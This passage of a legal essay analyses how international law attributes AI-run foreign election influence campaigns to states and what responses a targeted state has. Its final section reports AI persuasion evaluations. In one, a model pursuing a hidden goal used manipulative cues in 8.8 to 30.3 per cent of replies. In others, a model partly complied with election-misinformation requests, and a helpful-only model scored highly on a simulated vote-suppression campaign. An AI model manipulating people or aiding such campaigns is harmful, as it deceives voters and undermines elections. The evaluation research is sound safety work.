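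GoLaxy's founding and its chairman show a close relationship with the Chinese state, but neither makes the company's conduct attributable to China under the Commission's rules. Defense One (2025) reported that GoLaxy seemed to have worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive of the leak, describes the company as "state-aligned", which is not a legal category. According to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), the company denies any affiliation with a government agency. To make a claim against China, a target would need evidence like Gambashidze's notes, or a contract that tied a particular agency to a particular operation.

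*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) shows why such a document could exist in many places. GoLaxy is one of many Chinese companies that monitor and manipulate public opinion for customers including hospitals, universities, propaganda departments and police bureaus. Even authorities in small cities want contractors that can control thousands of fake accounts and cover foreign platforms. If a city police bureau ordered a campaign against voters abroad, Article 4 would make the order China's act, even if nobody in Beijing knew of it. Military and intelligence units are likelier customers for such a campaign, but they seldom publish what they buy.

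### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a ministry of state A hires a contractor, which rents an AI model and uses it to run agents. The agents pass material to influencers in state B who think they are working for a marketing firm.

| Part of the chain | Is its conduct A's? | What B would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Yes, under Article 4 | That the officials worked there |
| Contractor | Only under Article 8 | Instructions, or effective control of this campaign |
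| AI company | No, if it only sold access | Nothing, because B has no reason to rely on it |
| Agents | They follow whoever deploys them | Who deployed them, and for whom |
| Influencers | Only if they act on A's instructions | That a script or order came from A |

Attribution depends mainly on what the ministry asked the contractor to do. If the ministry orders a defined campaign, the campaign is attributable to A, including what the agents do. If it pays the contractor a retainer to "improve A's image" and asks no questions, the contractor's later decision to target an election is probably not attributable to A, and B is in much the same position as Nicaragua was with the contras.

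Attribution is weakest for the influencers. Under Article 8, a person's conduct is attributable to a state if the person in fact acts on its instructions, and the wording does not require the person to know this. The conduct of an influencer who reads out a script written by A's ministry could therefore be attributed to A, even if she believes a private company is paying her. An influencer paid to keep saying what she already thinks is not following instructions. Sometimes an influencer has no relationship with the state at all. emptywheel's *Doppelganger Debunking* (2024) reports that the Social Design Agency kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers, and warns that monitoring people is not the same as recruiting them.

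B can often avoid this problem by complaining about what A's officials did. If B can prove that they paid for and scripted the influencers' videos, it does not have to attribute the videos themselves to A, because the paying and scripting are A's own conduct, just as the support for the contras was the United States' own conduct. The same approach works for material that spreads by accident. When a chatbot repeats a state's fabrication, its answer is not that state's act, but it may be an effect of what the state did.

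### When agents depart from their instructions

The Commission wrote its rules with people in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules can cover software that chooses its own actions. Most of the debate concerns weapons. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argued that attribution needs a causal link between a human act and the breach. She thought the link might be too weak for a weapon that nobody can override after launch. She proposed treating such a weapon as if it were a private group under the state's direction and control.

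Gaeta (2024) replied in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the problem does not exist. The Commission deliberately left causation out of attribution, which is a legal decision about whose function a person was performing. If an officer launches an autonomous system as part of his job, the state has acted, whatever the system does next. Gaeta also found Boutin's argument inconsistent, because Boutin accepts that the officials who authorise a system provide the necessary link when an operator could theoretically stop it, and the same reasoning should apply when the operator could not.

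Gaeta's view is more persuasive, and it suits influence campaigns well. An AI agent that composes messages for State A's intelligence service is still the service's tool, as a typewriter would be, so the service remains responsible for what it writes. If the service tells its AI agents to argue with voters and they start sending false polling dates, those messages are A's conduct. Whether A intended to coerce anyone is a separate question under the non-intervention rule.

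Recent work mostly supports this result. Nayak and colleagues hold that Article 4 is enough for attribution whenever a state organ deploys the system, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by basing responsibility on the decision to authorise deployment. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants disagreed about whether AI poses new legal problems, but it concludes that existing rules still apply.

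The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* describes a possible "responsibility gap" and suggests several ways to close it. An agent depends completely on the state that supplies its computing power, so a court could treat it as a de facto organ of that state. The state can also stop the agent at any time, which looks like effective control. The International Law Commission wrote that a state can act only through people, but that condition could still be met because a person always has to start the agent.

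Other writers are more pessimistic. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state" and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. That is fair for agents run by private people but too broad for agents a government deploys. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that attribution depends on identifiable human intent. The Commission's articles do not generally require intent, though a particular rule may. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) emphasises effects, causation and foreseeability, which bear more on whether A broke a rule than on whether the conduct was A's.

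The main gap appears when a contractor runs the agents. Boutin suggested that Article 7 would cover a system that exceeded its orders, but Gaeta points out that Article 7 applies only to organs and similar bodies, not to private groups under Article 8. Under the Commission's more lenient approach to those groups, a state that gives lawful instructions generally does not bear the risk that a group will carry them out unlawfully. A court should ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

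Suppose state A's ministry tells its contractor to win over undecided voters by argument alone, and the contractor's agents send out false polling dates. A would probably be responsible if its officials supervised the campaign closely enough to have effective control. If they only signed the contract, A could plausibly say the agents had gone beyond the mission. A's responsibility for the same messages from the same software would depend on whether its own staff or a contractor had deployed it, which gives governments a clear reason to outsource.

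A treaty could remove that reason, but the text that Nayak and colleagues propose for cyber weapons would not remove it entirely. Their text would make a state responsible for autonomous actions within the terms of the deployment it authorised. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that it had kept strong human control and that the harm fell outside the system's programmed limits. For state organs, that exception would be more generous than Article 7, which already makes a state responsible even when its organ exceeds its orders.

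### What the Court accepts as proof

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof, and generally requires more certainty for more serious accusations. In the Bosnian case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide. It has never set a standard for proving intervention by propaganda. An accusation that A covertly tried to choose B's government is serious enough that B should expect to have to show it is much more than probably true, though perhaps with less certainty than for genocide.

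The Court can rely on inference. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. No one could prove who had laid them. The Court allowed indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. But it rejected Britain's claim that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, because the evidence was not certain enough.

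Much of the public evidence about influence campaigns would fail this test. The timing that led Fittarelli and colleagues to suspect Israel of calling for a revolt in Iran justifies suspicion but, as they acknowledged, leaves room for doubt. An internet address in A is even weaker evidence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that the fact that an operation originated on a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

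Much of the best evidence is secret. The United Kingdom maintains that states have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation, and a government can condemn a campaign without revealing its sources. If it sues at the International Court of Justice, however, it has to persuade judges who cannot see its intelligence files. The Court can ask the other side for documents but cannot force it to hand them over, and has been slow to draw conclusions from a refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld naval orders and the Court did not hold this against it. Governments can also make some of their evidence public, as the United States did when the FBI attached some of the Social Design Agency's own records to a 277-page court document on Doppelgänger.

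### Logs from AI companies and platforms

AI companies hold evidence that earlier claimants lacked, which may include a user's instructions, payment details and login times. Investigators can also match a model's output to posts that appear minutes later. This evidence can prove that a certain account produced a campaign, but it seldom proves who the user worked for unless the user says so or uploads a client's documents.

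In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) argue that when a civilian launches an autonomous cyberattack in wartime, the legal result depends on how much the person decided at launch and how much the system decided later. They say existing tools for governing AI do not record this. B would need the same information to show whether A's contractor chose to send false polling dates or only told its agents to win.

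Large numbers of agents make attribution even harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an environment in which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and warn that authorship becomes much harder to trace. If several clients share one platform, as a contractor's clients may, B would also have to show which client's instructions produced each post.

A court would also consider who is giving the evidence. In 1986 the Court gave more weight to witnesses with nothing to gain from the result, and treated press reports with caution. A's lawyers would argue that an American AI company is not neutral in a dispute between the United States and A, and would ask to see the raw logs. They would also question the company's wording. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a "Chinese state-sponsored group" had used Claude for espionage, but did not say whether the state had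 directed the operation. The United States sponsored the contras, but the Court still did not attribute their crimes to it.

B may not be able to get the logs. The company may be in a third country and may delete its data after a set period. If A runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside company has any logs.

### False flags and mistaken accusations

An operator can also make a falsehood seem to come from another state by forging official documents or impersonating a government agency. Smulders treats this "attribution manipulation" as a characteristic feature of subversive disinformation. If the public discovers the lie but not its true source, it blames the wrong government.

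AI makes such clues easy to plant. The operators behind the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writers were Russian, and a different operator could as easily ask it to add Russian grammatical mistakes. A hostile state C could therefore run pro-A personas in B and hide them badly on purpose, hoping that B would blame A and expel its ambassador. This could work even if the personas persuaded no voters. Linguistic clues should count for little unless other evidence supports them, such as payments or documents that an operator never expected anyone to see.

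The Romanian campaign, which a domestic party reportedly paid for, suggests that B can blame the wrong state even when nobody has tried to mislead it. If B wrongly blames A, it may damage relations with an innocent government while the real operator continues. If B retaliates with measures that are lawful only against a wrongdoer, it breaks the law itself. B may also treat its own citizens as foreign agents for repeating an argument they sincerely believed.

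### Responsibility without attribution

If B cannot attribute the campaign to A, it may still have a claim against a state that helped or failed to act. Under Article 16 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state that helps another state commit a wrong is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helper did it. If state C gave A a database of B's voters, knowing that A planned to send them false polling dates, C would probably be responsible for its help. Article 16 does not apply to a private AI company that sells A access to a model, because the company is not a state, and its home government is not responsible unless officials knowingly took part. The article also does not apply if the campaign belongs only to a private group, because the helper must be assisting another state.

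Due diligence covers more situations because B must prove that A knew about the campaign and did nothing, but not that A gave instructions. In *Corfu Channel* the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It found Albania responsible because Albania knew about the mines and did not warn the ships, although the Court never established who had laid them. B could similarly argue that A knew a company in its capital was sending false polling dates to B's voters and did nothing.

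A has a duty to make a reasonable effort, but it does not have to succeed. It would matter whether B had warned A, what A's police could legally do, and whether A acted against other companies but not this one. Just Security argues that states may also have to take care over AI agents that people develop or deploy on their territory. On that view, the AI company's home state might also owe B some care, though it could argue that the company's ban on the accounts was a reasonable response.

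Governments disagree about whether this duty applies online. The Institute for Law & AI cites the scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have addressed the question accept that it does. The United Kingdom and Israel have doubted that customary law yet contains such a duty for cyber operations. Even where the duty applies, it requires A to prevent only acts contrary to B's rights. If a campaign of true arguments would be lawful for A itself, it is hard to see why A must stop a private company from running one. Due diligence can therefore help B when B cannot prove who gave the orders, but not when B cannot prove coercion.

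The remedy may also be smaller. In the Bosnian case the Court held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it had not committed the genocide itself. The Court awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the killings. B could likewise be denied compensation if it could not show that a timely police raid on the contractor would have protected its election.

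## Other rules that apply, and what a targeted state may do

Even if state A's use of AI personas against state B is not coercive, it may still violate sovereignty, self-determination, some old texts on propaganda, or human rights law, none of which requires coercion. B can also respond in ways that do not depend on A having broken any rule, and governments have mostly preferred these.

### Sovereignty

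Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory and government. The 1986 ruling on American flights over Nicaragua showed that one state can breach another's sovereignty without coercing it. Governments disagree about whether a remote operation over the internet can do so.

The UK Government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it offers "a sufficient or clear basis" for prohibiting cyber conduct that the non-intervention rule does not already prohibit. Smulders treats this position as the notable exception among governments and experts. She traces the majority view, that sovereignty does prohibit some such conduct, to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the International Court's predecessor held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule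 permits it.

Governments in the majority differ on what breaks the rule. Germany and the Netherlands, among others, endorse the tests in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, according to CCDCOE. Under those tests, a remote operation is a breach if it causes damage in B, or if it interferes with or usurps "inherently governmental functions", the tasks that only a state may perform, such as holding elections. France sets a lower bar and counts any unauthorised penetration of a state's systems as a breach.

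Personas that only argue probably would not breach sovereignty under any of these tests. They do not enter B's computers, and B's officials can still register voters, open the polls and count the ballots. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* applies the tests to a state that spreads "alternative facts" during a foreign election and finds no breach of sovereignty. Smulders proposes a more flexible approach that considers the function a campaign targets, its audience, and its timing and scale. She would place single false stories below the threshold and examine campaigns aimed at decision-makers more closely. She presents this only as a proposal because neither states nor experts agree that a threshold exists.

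The rule on sovereignty is more useful when A does something besides persuade. Smulders counts misinforming people about when and where to vote as interference with an election. She also notes that a breach of sovereignty does not require intent. If A's agents start spreading false polling dates on their own, without any official wanting them to, B might fail to prove intervention but still have a claim for breach of sovereignty.

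The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that a state's agents violate another state's sovereignty if they run a cyber operation against it while on its territory. If an officer of A secretly travels to B and runs the accounts from there, A could therefore be in breach, even if every post would have been lawful from home. AI makes that risk easier to avoid, because a model that writes in the local idiom lets A do from home what used to require someone in B.

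Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, defends a much narrower rule. He accepts that it covers operations on the target's territory and remote ones that exercise sovereign authority there, such as gathering evidence for the police, but not other remote operations, even against the computers that run an election. If he is right, a hacked vote count is unlawful only as intervention, and B cannot rely on sovereignty against a campaign of words.

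### Self-determination

Jens David Ohlin prefers to base the case against election interference on self-determination, a people's right to decide its political status and the first right listed in both UN human rights covenants of 1966. His *Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* compares this framework with two others, cyberwar and sovereignty with non-intervention. *The Promise of Self-Determination* (Ohlin 2020) describes sovereignty and non-intervention as a shortcoming of the debate on election interference and calls self-determination a "long-ignored right".

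A people exercises this right mainly through elections, and the choice is its own only if its members make it. When foreigners pose as members, they take part in a decision that does not belong to them. This argument fits A's personas well because they work entirely by impersonating B's citizens. It also avoids much of the difficulty over effects, because Ohlin judges the danger of interference by the disruption it could cause rather than the damage it did.

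If foreigners do wrong simply by taking part in an election, Barack Obama's open warning to British voters in 2016 looks like a wrong too. Ohlin's supporters can answer that Obama only addressed the voters, whereas a foreigner in disguise takes part as if one of them. That seems right, but the wrong then depends mostly on disguise, which the covenants do not mention. Courts and governments also developed the right of self-determination mainly for colonies and occupied peoples, and national positions on cyber operations usually discuss elections under intervention or sovereignty.

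Philipp Rothkirch relies on the treaty form of the right to self-determination and thinks it is easier to show that disinformation violates the treaty, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The covenants require their parties to respect self-determination, and they don't limit this duty to a party's own people. But a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. China has ratified only the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and the United States only the one on civil and political rights, so neither could rely on a covenant against the other.

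### The old rules on propaganda

Governments have tried to regulate propaganda directly. The 1936 Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace was a response to radio, which let a government speak to foreign audiences "over the heads of their government", in a phrase Smulders quotes. The parties agreed to stop broadcasts that incited people abroad against internal order or security. They also agreed to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that those responsible knew, or should have known, were false.

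That second duty fits a campaign like Storm-1516's far better than "coercion" does. But the United States never joined the convention, and the United Kingdom, France and several others withdrew in the 1980s. The convention also concerns broadcasting, so B would have to persuade a court that it covers social media accounts. Few states have joined a 1952 convention on the right of correction, which recommends measures against false reports likely to injure friendly relations.

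The UN General Assembly's 1981 declaration on intervention and interference contains the broadest ban. It calls on states to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" aimed at interfering in another state, which would cover A's personas if they attacked a candidate or the government. But the declaration has little standing as customary law, and A's lawyers can cite the Western votes against it to argue that many states considered a broad ban on hostile propaganda and rejected it.

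### What B owes its own voters

Human rights law is of little use to B against A. States owe human rights duties mainly to people under their jurisdiction, and B's voters at home are normally under B's jurisdiction. The recent case law therefore concerns B's duties to them.

In *Bradshaw and Others v United Kingdom* (2025), members of Parliament complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government had breached the right to free elections under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it had not properly investigated credible allegations of Russian interference and had no adequate legal defences against it. The Court held that a state may have to take protective measures if interference by a hostile state creates a real risk of destroying the very essence of that right. *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections* describes the case as the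 first in which the Court linked foreign disinformation to the right.

The judges refused to create a separate duty to investigate, but said that a flagrant failure to investigate credible allegations could still raise an issue, because a government that ignores a threat cannot defend against it.

The Court ruled unanimously for the United Kingdom. It found shortcomings in the country's first response, but pointed to two independent inquiries and three later Acts of Parliament. Among other things, the new laws limited foreign spending on election campaigns, required digital campaign material to name its promoter, and made foreign interference a crime. Because governments do not agree on which defences work, the Court allowed them a wide choice. It later refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber. De Naeyer (2026) concludes in *The Bradshaw Show* that the case had no real winners or losers.

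The Court accepted that nobody can accurately assess how an influence campaign affects individual voters, and held that governments do not have to wait for such proof before they act. That standard is much easier for B to meet than a non-intervention test that requires significant effects. But the Court was judging the United Kingdom's defences, and it did not hold that Russia, which was not a party, broke international law. The right also covers only elections to a legislature, so it did not apply to the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, even though referendums may be easier to influence than elections.

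### Responses that need no breach

B may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, without showing that A broke any rule. It may publish what it knows about the accounts, cancel a summit or end voluntary aid. It may also expel A's diplomats, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows a state to declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time without giving reasons.

Sanctions on individuals usually fall into the same group, because no general rule obliges B to admit A's propagandists or let them use B's banks. The exceptions are when B has promised otherwise, for instance in an investment treaty, or when it freezes A's own property, which state immunity may protect.

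The European Union's sanctions regime for "hybrid" threats from Russia is the most developed example. The EU created it on 8 October 2024 to target people and organisations behind Russian actions that undermine democracy, stability or security in the EU and its member states. The criteria do not require a finding that Russia broke international law. According to the Council of the EU's *Russia's hybrid activities* (2026), member states have extended the regime to 9 October 2027.

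On 16 November 2026 the EU added the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger, to its sanctions list, along with 24 of its staff and six commentators. The listed staff include caricaturists, a system administrator and the agency's "chief ideologue", according to Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026). After these additions the regime covered 111 individuals and 21 entities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). Those listed face the usual travel bans and asset freezes.

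The immediate effect is probably small, because the agency had been under other EU sanctions since 2023 and Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees. Martin reports that the EU could later use other measures under the new regime, including bans on transactions involving servers and network equipment, which might matter more to a company that runs fake websites.

The EU also stated that Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official whom the FBI identified in the company's notes, must approve its major interference operations. That is close to what B would need to prove to legally attribute a contractor's conduct to A. The EU could freeze the company's assets without making that attribution.

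### Countermeasures

Countermeasures are different because they would normally be unlawful. B might suspend a trade agreement with A, or break into A's servers and disable the personas, and justify either act by A's earlier breach. The rules on countermeasures are in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, and the United Kingdom's 2021 statement accepts most of them.

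B may take countermeasures only if A has breached an obligation it owed to B and the conduct is legally attributable to A. Their purpose must be to make A stop or repair the harm, not to punish it, and they must be proportionate to the injury. B may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and as far as possible it should choose measures it can reverse.

Before it acts, B must normally call on A to stop, and must offer to negotiate. The British government does not think notice is always necessary when a state responds to a covert intrusion, since a warning could reveal secret capabilities or make the response useless. It says any decision to skip the warning must be necessary and proportionate.

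An influence campaign aimed at an election may end before the targeted state can identify who is behind it. A's personas might operate for six weeks and disappear on polling day. If B traces them to A only afterwards, there may be nothing left to stop, although B could still press for reparation. The United Kingdom suggests treating a wider pattern of short operations as one breach. This would help a state that faces the same operator at every election, but not one that faces a single campaign.

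States also disagree about whether B's allies may take countermeasures on its behalf. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the state that suffered the acts it had examined could take proportionate countermeasures in response. The Commission left the question open in 2001. Estonia argued in 2019 that other states may take such countermeasures, France rejected this the same year, and in 2022 Canada found too little state practice to support it.

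Small states have the most to gain from collective countermeasures, because B suspending a fisheries agreement on its own may have little effect on A. However, powerful countries could appoint themselves enforcers in disputes whose facts they cannot check, and one mistaken accusation could produce several unlawful responses instead of one. The right to self-determination might strengthen the case for collective action. The Court held in 1995 that states owe respect for that right to the whole international community, so a campaign that violated it would give other states a legal interest of their own. The EU's sanctions avoid the dispute over collective countermeasures, because its members can refuse someone a visa without an earlier breach.

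### How the legal label changes the choice

| Response | Must A have broken the law? | Must the campaign be legally A's? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the evidence | No | No | May reveal sources or spread the falsehoods |
| Expelling diplomats | No | No | A can expel B's in return |
| Travel bans and asset freezes on individuals | Usually not | No | B's own courts may review the evidence |
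| Suspending a treaty duty owed to A | Yes | Yes | Must be proportionate and aim to make A stop or repair |
| Disabling A's servers | Yes, if this would breach A's sovereignty | Yes | The same, and B must avoid harming other countries |
| Armed force | Yes, and it must be an armed attack | Yes | Not available against a campaign of words |

If B can show that the personas amount to intervention, it may use every response in the table except force. It can also demand that A stop and make reparation, and it could sue if a court has jurisdiction. If the personas broke no rule, B may use only the first three responses in the table, though it could also run its own open campaign in A, since persuasion that is lawful for A is lawful for B too.

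A breach of sovereignty also permits countermeasures, though a less serious wrong justifies only a milder response. Under the British view, a British government that could not prove coercion could not justify suspending a treaty by claiming a breach of sovereignty. But it would not need that justification to disable servers abroad, provided the operation did not itself amount to intervention.

B also takes a legal risk if it disables A's servers because it judges the personas coercive. If a court later decides that they were only persuasive, B will have broken the law on the majority view of sovereignty. Expelling a diplomat carries no such risk, which may help to explain why Germany responded to Storm-1516 with a summons and support for sanctions.

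### The danger of a broad rule

A rule that treated foreign persuasion as unlawful would help governments that fear their own citizens. North Korea has accused South Korea of violating its territorial sovereignty by dropping propaganda leaflets and broadcasting over the border. Iran reads the law as protecting its control of its information system. Under a broad rule, such governments could call a foreign broadcaster the instrument of an intervening state and local journalists that state's agents.

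Russia requires organisations, media outlets and individuals to carry the label "foreign agent". The European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that this law and its application were arbitrary and had created "an environment of suspicion and mistrust" towards independent voices. In *Bradshaw* the Court cited that ruling and warned governments not to restrict information more than necessary, especially before an election. It also mentioned the risk that a state might use such measures to interfere in its own elections.

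Supporters of a broader rule reply that it would bind states, not individual speakers. A finding that state A intervened in state B gives B rights against A, but no right to jail a citizen who repeated A's arguments, and B's human rights duties still apply. This is legally correct, but less reassuring where courts do not enforce those duties.

They can also say, correctly, that repressive governments censor without waiting for international law to allow it. But other governments can now object that foreign news is lawful, and that objection would be weaker if the law treated unwelcome information from abroad as coercion.

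A better reply is to regulate disguise, money and automation rather than opinions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, takes roughly this approach in a report that the *Bradshaw* judgment quotes at length. It doubts that the content of candidates' messages could justify annulling an election. But it wants online political advertising to identify its sponsor and the technique used to spread it, and accepts that states might ban paid advertising that uses AI to target small groups of voters. It also holds that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. Such rules would expose A's personas without anyone having to judge whether their arguments were true.

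Disclosure rules, including "foreign agent" labels, can also be abused, and the risk depends largely on whom they cover. A law limited to people who act on a foreign government's instructions uses roughly the test for attributing a contractor's conduct to a state. But a law that covers anyone with foreign funding or contacts can reach almost any charity or newspaper.

The EU's measures do not fit the disguise test neatly. In March 2022 it banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which operated under their own names, and the EU's General Court rejected RT France's challenge, which relied partly on freedom of expression. In September 2026 the EU sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, a former head of RT France, for information manipulation and interference, according to the Council of the EU's *Russian hybrid threats* (2026). The November list includes Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent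 for RT, whom the EU accuses of amplifying Storm-1516.

The EU can argue that these people served a coordinated state operation and can challenge their listings in court, while few of the people Russia labels could do so with much hope of success. But European governments have banned some openly foreign media themselves, which makes it harder for them to tell others that such media deserve protection.

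## What persuasion evaluations can and cannot show in law

AI companies now test whether their models could do the work of state A's personas, and some of these persuasion evaluations closely resemble the facts of a legal case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model scored near the top of a test in which it ran a simulated campaign to keep voters at home. If A used a model of similar ability against state B, B's lawyers could cite this result in court to help prove what A could have foreseen. However, it would be weak evidence of coercion and no evidence of who ran the campaign.

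### What the tests measure

The most direct test has people talk to a model and measures whether they change their minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the studies on public policy, participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them to one side, or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated the proposal again and could offer to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

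People who chatted with the model moved towards the assigned side more often than people who read the cards, and more of them agreed to sign. They were not significantly more likely to give money. Because the control group also read one-sided material, the result measures how much conversation adds to the effect of reading. That comparison suits the legal question fairly well, since B has to explain how A's personas differ from older propaganda.

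The results depended heavily on place and subject. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants responded significantly differently from British or American ones. The model had the most effect on financial decisions, less on policy and the least on health. A court assessing how AI personas affect Moldovan voters could therefore learn little from a study of American volunteers.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeded. An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When instructed to use such cues, Gemini included at least one in 30.3 per cent of its replies. When given a hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone, it did so in 8.8 per cent. The lower figure is the study's closest measure of unprompted manipulation, though Gemini still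 had a side to argue for and a goal to hide.

Manipulating people more often did not make the model more persuasive on policy. Both sets of instructions had about the same effect, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change opinions less. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that a ranking of models by how much they manipulate in one task does not hold in another, and that the most extreme rates of manipulation appeared only when the instructions openly permitted it. Both findings are reasons for caution about any single score.

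Developers also test whether a model will help someone interfere in an election. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test using 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67 per cent of the harmful requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. When a simulated user kept pressing for something harmful over a longer conversation, the model responded appropriately about 90 per cent of the time.

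Some of the failures were partial. Asked for a novel scene about a deceptive phone call on polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well in a real call. Another user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time but also described how to put such a list together. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

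These tests work best on requests that reveal their purpose. Many real operators asked for translations, article edits or status reports, which look like ordinary office work. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a state could not have used the model.

Anthropic's campaign simulation most closely resembles A's operation. The company gives a model tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track results on several simulated social media platforms, and tells it to run a campaign for several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit posting, so the model has to adapt. In one scenario, the model tries to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it looks for a country's social divisions and inflames them with emotional messages.

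Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. It tests a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure ability rather than willingness. That variant of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on suppressing votes and 28.5 on inflaming divisions, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The fully trained model refused to take part. As recently as April, on an earlier version of the test, only two models had completed more than half the tasks without safeguards, and Anthropic thought both would still need substantial human direction.

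The score measures how well the model ran the campaign, not how many votes would have changed. Claude also played the social media users the campaign was trying to influence. Simulated users may be unreliable substitutes for real people, since Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

### How safety policies treat manipulation

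Developers use these results to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its capability thresholds in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to additional harm at a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

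Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company sees less need for very costly protection of the model's weights, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. It may also consider whether rival models offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgment with limited external accountability.

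Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. It assesses manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with EU and Californian rules. A model reaches Tier 1 of that framework if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

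Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored too high for the test to distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. Simulated users also cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief over time. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test. Its caution is scientifically reasonable, but it leaves a court with a near-maximum score and no finding on whether the model crossed the company's own threshold.

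In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks, keeping the framework for a narrower set of severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Without a persuasion threshold, OpenAI has less reason to publish formal findings on how persuasive its models are. Its threat reports may still be more useful to B than such findings, because they describe what particular users did.

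In the European Union, developers also assess manipulation because regulators expect it. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The manipulation category covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it includes campaigns aimed at voters and at members of a parliament.

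Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans some manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The researchers also count the attempt as a harm, because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when it fails.

These European rules do little to restrain A. The Code applies to companies that choose to sign it. The AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and A would probably describe its personas in those terms.

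### Matching the tests to the legal elements

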